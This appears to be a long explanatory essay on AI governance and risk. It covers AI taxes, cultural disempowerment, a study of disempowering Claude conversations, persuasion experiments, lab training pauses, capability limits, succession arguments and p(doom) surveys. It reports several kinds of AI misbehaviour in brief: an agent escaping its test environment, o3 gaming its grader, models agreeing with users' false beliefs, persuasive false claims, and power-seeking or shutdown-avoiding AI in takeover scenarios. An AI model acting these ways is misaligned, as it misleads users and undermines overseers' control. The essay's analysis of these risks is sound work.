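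Companies could still cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud firms that run the models to keep independent records. If those proved unreliable, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway sets standard prices when it taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. The researchers admit that nobody has solved the technical problems with the two simpler methods, and that a firm running a freely available model on its own computers might escape the tax. Other countries might also object, as the United States did when it threatened European governments with tariffs for taxing digital services.

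Two features of the tax could make it less useful when people needed it most. Irwin and colleagues would set it as a percentage of the price, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, so revenue would hold up only if purchases of AI services grew fast enough to compensate. They would also tax only sales to final customers, to avoid discouraging firms from using AI to make other things. But Drago and Laine expect more and more of the economy to consist of automated companies selling to one another, and the tax wouldn't cover those sales. Irwin and colleagues say their proposal is for a period when people are still the main consumers. After that, governments would have to tax the machines' owners or the machines' own wealth.

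Passing a tax early doesn't guarantee that people will keep receiving the money. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices left Alaska short of revenue, its governor vetoed about half of the annual payment to residents from the state's oil fund. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later, ruling that the payment had to compete with other spending in each year's budget. Alaskans still receive a payment, and its size is still a major issue in state elections. They can vote against politicians who cut it, and people living on an AI tax would need to keep that power.

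## Would people choose to stay in charge?

Alaskans watch what politicians do with their oil money and vote accordingly. People who could get good advice from AI on every question might stop paying that kind of attention, and then their votes would do little to keep them in charge. Or they might pay attention and want to stay in control, but find that they can't limit their use of AI while others press ahead with it.

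### A culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues use *culture* to cover beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat customs as competing to spread, somewhat as genes do. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spreads partly because the communities that adopt it do better. Other ideas spread by exploiting human weaknesses, though the worst have tended to die out along with their followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today.

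On this account, human customs suit human life fairly well partly because every custom has needed living people to pass it on. AI could take over that role. If AI systems write most of the stories, choose which ones each person sees and learn from the results, an idea can spread because machines reproduce it easily, and a doctrine as hard on its followers as the Shakers' could outlast all of them.

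People would have good reasons to let this happen. Few have a friend with unlimited patience, and an AI companion can seem like one. Once enough conversation, news and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it is at a disadvantage, like someone who goes to court without a lawyer. Societies took years to learn to deal with spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new tricks faster than people learn to recognise them.

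However, the old limit on harmful customs never worked very quickly. Tobacco kills up to half of its long-term users, and smoking still spread around the world. It declined in rich countries because researchers linked it to cancer and governments taxed and restricted it, not because societies of smokers collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people also deliberately shape their culture, through schools and public criticism. If deliberate correction is the main limit on harmful customs, much depends on whether people who rely on AI still notice when something is bad for them.

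### Asking a machine what to do

*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models sort and summarise the conversations. Two of the paper's authors did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

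They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may be just as able to live as they want.

A single conversation seldom reveals what a person values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion or write a message that the user sends to their partner word for word. Doctors also have the potential to disempower patients, who depend on them for treatment and for an understanding of their illness, but most patients are better off for relying on them.

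Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

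The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

Users mostly asked for this. They wanted to know whether they were in the right and what to say next, and they seldom argued with the answer. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. Approval was lower when users had acted against their values, but not when they had come to believe something false. A company that trains its models on user ratings would therefore get little warning that users were forming false beliefs.

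The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, people had come to trust it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

None of this shows people losing control of their societies, since someone who lets Claude write a break-up message still has a job and a vote. But the study is relevant to Tom Davidson's hope that truthful assistants would warn people who were losing their influence, because it suggests some people prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

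### Can machines change people's minds?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against highly skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

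The researchers also recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After each conversation, the volunteer could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Volunteers who had heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

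Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

People also have to be willing to have such conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved it by 21 points.

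One reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic at all, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. But this explains only part of the gap. On a fuller scale of three questions, the covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. If they had no effect on people who never saw them, the average effect on everyone else was

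0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

which is still only about a sixth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. Passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

A company that wanted to change its users' politics would therefore probably have to do so openly, and the users could object. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, so political campaigns may well use AI openly anyway.

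These results are less reassuring about the slow cultural change that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many bring up their marriages and want its opinion. Eight weeks is also short compared with the decades over which customs change.

### Communities that say no

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, decide device by device which technologies to accept. Each church district of a few dozen families agrees on its own rules, considering how a device would affect their families and community as well as whether it is useful. Many districts let people ride in cars but not own them, since car owners might drift away from their neighbours. Some allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house, or let a tractor power machinery in the barn but use horses in the fields.

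The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to roughly 400,000, because they have large families and most of their children stay. So a community can turn down much of modern technology for a century and thrive. But the Amish have done this inside a country that accepted the technology and protected the people who didn't. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They still have to pay the same price for land as everyone else, and in many settlements most families have given up farming for carpentry and other trades, partly because farms cost too much. People who refused AI would need similar tolerance from their neighbours and land they could afford.

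Chess tournament organisers ban computer help and punish cheats, so a player who does without it doesn't lose to one who uses it. But the international federation for correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move, allows computer help, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. The ban in ordinary tournaments works because players and spectators want a contest between people. Someone with an insurance claim usually wants the money, so an insurer that kept its human staff couldn't count on the same loyalty from customers.

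Voters have also started to reject the data centres that AI runs in. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

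These votes show that ordinary people can still defeat some very rich companies. But a company that loses in one town can build in the next, or abroad, and the first town has the same AI as everyone else but not the tax revenue. The votes would slow AI down only if so many places turned companies away that computing power became scarce, which might happen even if voters only meant to protect their own water.

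### Can the AI companies hold back?

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be so good at hacking that the company's own rules would class the danger as critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new OpenAI procedure. Monitoring software must raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent escaped from its test environment.

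OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The simplest version of the competition argument predicts that no company would stop while its rivals carried on. The pauses are only weak evidence against it, because both followed a security failure, neither lasted more than two weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start again.

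The heads of the companies say they want something more lasting. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could suit whichever company is ahead.

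Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz’s *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Anyone who enforced such a limit would need to know what the companies were doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and what the company uses its computing power for.

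On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of pᵢ each time, then

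loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right piece a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gave it a one in five chance would have a perplexity of 5. A limit would therefore be a perplexity that no company's model could go below until people could reliably monitor it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before and published his company's scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss, from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it describes a model before reinforcement learning, which gives the model much of its capability. A company could stay within the limit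 and still build a more powerful agent by doing more reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity alone would encourage the type of training that taught OpenAI's o3 to follow its grader.

Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without these details, a careful company would have to trust its rivals to keep to the limit.

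Even talking about a joint slowdown may be legally risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect agreed not to compete when they publicly supported slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law exists for good reason, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can charge more for worse ones. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

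Governments could avoid this problem by setting the limits themselves. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI improves, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start.

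Even if Congress passed all three bills, a company in China could still train a more powerful model. No one can exclude a country from AI research the way chess organisers can exclude anyone who breaks their ban. In 2026 the leading American companies showed more willingness to slow down than we would expect from the competition argument, but they still had no way to make one another do it.

### People who would welcome successors

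Some people wouldn't keep humans in charge even if they could. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec argued that humans already pass on much of what matters through culture instead of genes. He thought that once machines could maintain and improve that culture, it would no longer depend on people, and the machines would be humanity's children in that sense.

Moravec didn't think much would be lost, because he believed a person is a pattern that could exist in another material. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain bit by bit with a computer simulation. The patient notices no difference at any stage and ends up as a machine.

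Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He made that case in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 why he considers it inevitable:

1. No single authority runs the world or can impose one view of what should happen.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence functions.
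3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton also compares AI systems to children. Good parents try to teach their children decent values but don't insist on controlling them once they grow up.

The first step of Sutton's argument relies on coordination being difficult, which the events of 2026 only partly support. The fourth step is doubtful as a general rule, since the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power. Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be bad and worth delaying, as death is.

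The comparison with children also leaves out that children usually take over because their parents have grown old, not because they killed them. Most of the world's eight billion people never agreed to make AI their heir. Nearly every moral theory condemns killing people against their will, so the case for succession is much stronger if humans die out peacefully, perhaps because they choose to have fewer children.

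Philosophers disagree about whether a voluntary end to humanity would be bad. Some think extinction is bad only because it harms the people who live through it, and a voluntary end might harm nobody. Others agree with Derek Parfit that most of the loss would be the future that would otherwise have followed. Parfit's view might seem to favour keeping humans, but it also supports Moravec's best argument, which is that machines with lives at least as good as human ones might make up for the loss.

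But that requires the machines to have lives that are good for them, and nobody knows whether they would be conscious. A superintelligence that filled the galaxy with titanium cubes might leave nothing in it that Moravec would have valued. His robot surgeon doesn't settle the question, because it copies a particular person, whereas companies train today's systems on text and rewards, which might not produce a conscious being. People could spend centuries finding out before they decided, but they couldn't reverse their own extinction.

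People might also reasonably prefer their own kind to more impressive successors, much as parents wouldn't exchange their child for a more gifted one. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that siding with humans is unlike racism because it doesn't have to rest on any claim that humans are superior or matter more to the universe. This loyalty would justify keeping humanity going, but not cruelty to machines that could suffer.

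Teslo came across both kinds of view in San Francisco. She quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and says she has overheard people call human extinction acceptable if something better follows. She thinks this is a minority opinion. What she calls "handoverism" is much more common. Its supporters want humans to survive but want an AI to decide where civilisation goes.

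Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. If the AI did know better than people what would be good for them, overruling it would make their lives worse. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks when most of humanity would have consented.

The question of consent would remain even if someone proved the AI was benevolent. John Stuart Mill argued that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A permanent handover would also bind people who haven't been born yet. People could instead put an AI in charge for ten years and then vote on whether to continue. But the vote might have little effect if Paul Christiano is right that machines doing nearly all the world's work could stop anyone from undoing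 the change.

The AI company employee who told Teslo that he expects permanent rule by an AI made no such argument for it. He just thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence. He accepts this outcome because he predicts that people won't hold back, but he is helping to make that prediction come true by working at one of the companies that would need to hold back. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned after working at two of those companies.

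## What the probability estimates measure

People who work on AI often estimate the probability that it will lead to disaster, which they call their *p(doom)*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Much of that gap is real disagreement about AI, but some of it exists because people are answering different questions.

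Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the death of all humans within a decade. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI that is smarter than people. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were estimating the chance of much milder outcomes. They gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, but a disaster could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, about one in 8,000 of the world's population, or cost more than $100 billion. Someone could agree with those experts and still think extinction almost impossible.

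### What the surveys ask

The best-known figures come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The most recently published, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports answers from 2024. Over half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Most of these researchers were academics, so the result is hard to dismiss as company marketing.

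The wording of the question makes a difference. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each of the 2,778 respondents one of three versions.

| What would cause extinction or disempowerment (2023 survey) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

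The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The estimates in the second row are higher than those in the first, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster and so can't be more probable than disaster from any of them. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views. The most likely explanation is that the mention of losing control gave people a specific scenario to imagine, which made the disaster seem more probable.

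The time limit made less difference. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey* thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. The equal medians suggest that most respondents agreed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in 2023, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 2024 figure of "over half" is a clear rise from 38% but hardly any rise from 51%.

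All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 9% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that people survive but are disempowered, and another thinks the reverse. Both would answer 10%. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and there is some evidence that the share is low, since researchers often seem more worried about other outcomes. A headline saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would therefore be wrong.

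### Who answers

Surveys can also go wrong by attracting people who already worry about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median. People who attend a talk on whether AI will destroy humanity are not a random sample, but the slightly different wording and improvements in AI since the earlier survey may also partly explain the gap.

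AI Impacts tried to avoid this. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues for AI research, and 15% of them replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

A low response rate could still bias the results. About 10% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. If all of these people gave the highest answers and were removed, the median would still be 5%, because so many people chose 5% that it is also the answer at about the 45th percentile. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

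This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a small group of worried researchers. But it also makes the result less informative. If people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, the number may reflect general unease more than knowledge. Publishing a paper on neural networks also doesn't make someone an expert on war, disease or how governments respond to a crisis.

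Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Some of that is unavoidable, since researchers can't be asked about extinction without mentioning it. But AI Impacts asks half of its respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction.

Language models give an answer similar to the researchers'. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question, word for word, to hundreds of models and analysed the answers from 241. This adds very little evidence about the risk. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of discussion of these surveys, so they may be repeating what people have said.

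### Experts and forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament comparing the predictions of AI experts with those of *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The participants spent months reading and criticising one another's reasons, but the two groups ended up about as far apart as they began.

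The institute then tried to find out why. In a project it reported in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the question. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, so a future in which people lived comfortably under the control of machines wouldn't have counted.

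The organisers had suspected that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other or expected different things to happen in the next few years. They found little support for either explanation. They asked which discoveries before 2030 would change people's minds, and one of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two sides.

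The two sides differed more about the distant future and about who has the burden of proof. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. The worried group thought that building something more intelligent than people is obviously dangerous, and that anyone who calls it safe should have to show why. Two people who start from these positions can read the same report about an agent that escaped from a test and reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

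The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong, but not soon.

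The forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will advance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. An OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in 2026.

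If a low estimate for 2100 depends on AI improving slowly, these results are a reason to raise it. They are a weaker reason for someone who expects AI to improve fast but thinks people will keep control of it.

A single number also doesn't show the forecaster's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

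### Building a number out of six others

A forecaster can break the question into steps instead of guessing the final number directly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers the period up to 2070. He gave a probability for each of six claims, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outdo humans at important tasks | 65% |
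| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

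The chance that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. This is an estimate of permanent disempowerment through an AI takeover. It doesn't require anyone to die, and it leaves out the slower route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI systems do what their operators ask.

The main advantage of this method is that it lets people see where they disagree. Someone who has watched the progress of the past few years might raise the first probability from 65% to 95%, which would make the result 7.5%. If MIRI's account of training also persuaded them to raise the third from 40% to 80%, the result would be 15%. If they instead preferred Amodei's account of humanlike characters and lowered the third to 10%, it would be 1.9%. The result therefore depends heavily on the evidence about whether AI systems pursue aims of their own, while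 another year of impressive products can't raise it much once the first probability is close to 100%.

Small changes to the individual probabilities also have a large effect on the result. If every probability in the table were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 1.6%. If each were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it would be 12.7%. Hardly anyone can tell whether the chance of a claim like the fourth is 55% or 75%, so the calculation can't be used to tell a 1.6% risk from a 12.7% risk. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of the report went through the same six claims and got answers from far below 1% to over 75%.

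A more technical problem is that the claims are connected. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If alignment is hard, claims 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If it is easy, they have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, exactly as in Carlsmith's table, and multiplying them gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.104

But the true chance that all three hold is the average of the two products:

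(0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.223

With the other three claims included, the total is 11% instead of 5%. The 5% figure is too low because anyone who has accepted claim 3 has already learned that alignment is probably hard, and should then give claim 4 about 84% instead of 65%. Carlsmith's method doesn't require this error, since he states each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. But it is hard to really assume that three doubtful claims are true when judging the fourth, and people who fail to do so will get an answer that is too low.

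Breaking the question up can also make the answer too high. Someone who accepts the list may stop thinking about anything that isn't on it, such as a treaty that halts development in 2040 or a war that destroys most of the chip factories.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Anyone can test a weather forecaster's estimates by taking all the days on which she gave a 30% chance of rain and counting how often it rained. Nobody can test estimates of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did.

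Humanity's survival so far is the closest thing to frequency data on human extinction. People have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the chance of natural extinction in an average century is probably well below 1%. This record is useful for estimating the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but it is very little help in estimating the risk from AI, because none of those centuries contained a superintelligence.

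Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which is higher than the betting odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison illustrates the problem of false precision. People who bet on the nomination lose money if they judge badly, and the result will be known in 2028. Alexander's estimate has neither check, yet "one in three" sounds as exact as a betting price. He doesn't seem to intend that precision, since he has given two different figures.

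The way people are asked to state a probability can affect their answers more than what they know. In a study that Grace discusses, Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the chance of extinction as "1 in" some number. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

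Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and a researcher who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. If the higher numbers were mistakes, more thought should lower them, but researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. These replies are reasonable for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work. Polls of the general public are more vulnerable to the effect, and a poll that asks only for percentages can't show whether respondents would have given a much smaller number in another format.

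Defenders of the estimates usually argue that people have to make decisions anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has an objective probability of disaster, but still considers experts' guesses useful for setting priorities. Grace argues that every policy is a bet on the future, whether or not anyone states the odds. A government that lets AI companies do as they like is acting as if the risk were small. Pinker calls most stories of AI doom preposterous, which also implies a low probability, and giving a number would make his view easier to compare with other people's estimates.

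For some decisions a very rough number is enough. Suppose that a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% implies that it would save

8 billion × 0.0038 × 0.1 ≈ 3 million lives

on average, and the experts' 3% implies 24 million. Either figure would justify spending a lot of money on better security at AI companies, so the two groups could support it without settling their argument. A worldwide halt of the kind MIRI wants is different, because it would also delay any medicines and wealth that advanced AI might bring. Whether it is worth that price depends on whether the risk is closer to 0.4% or to 90%, and on how much of it a halt would actually remove.
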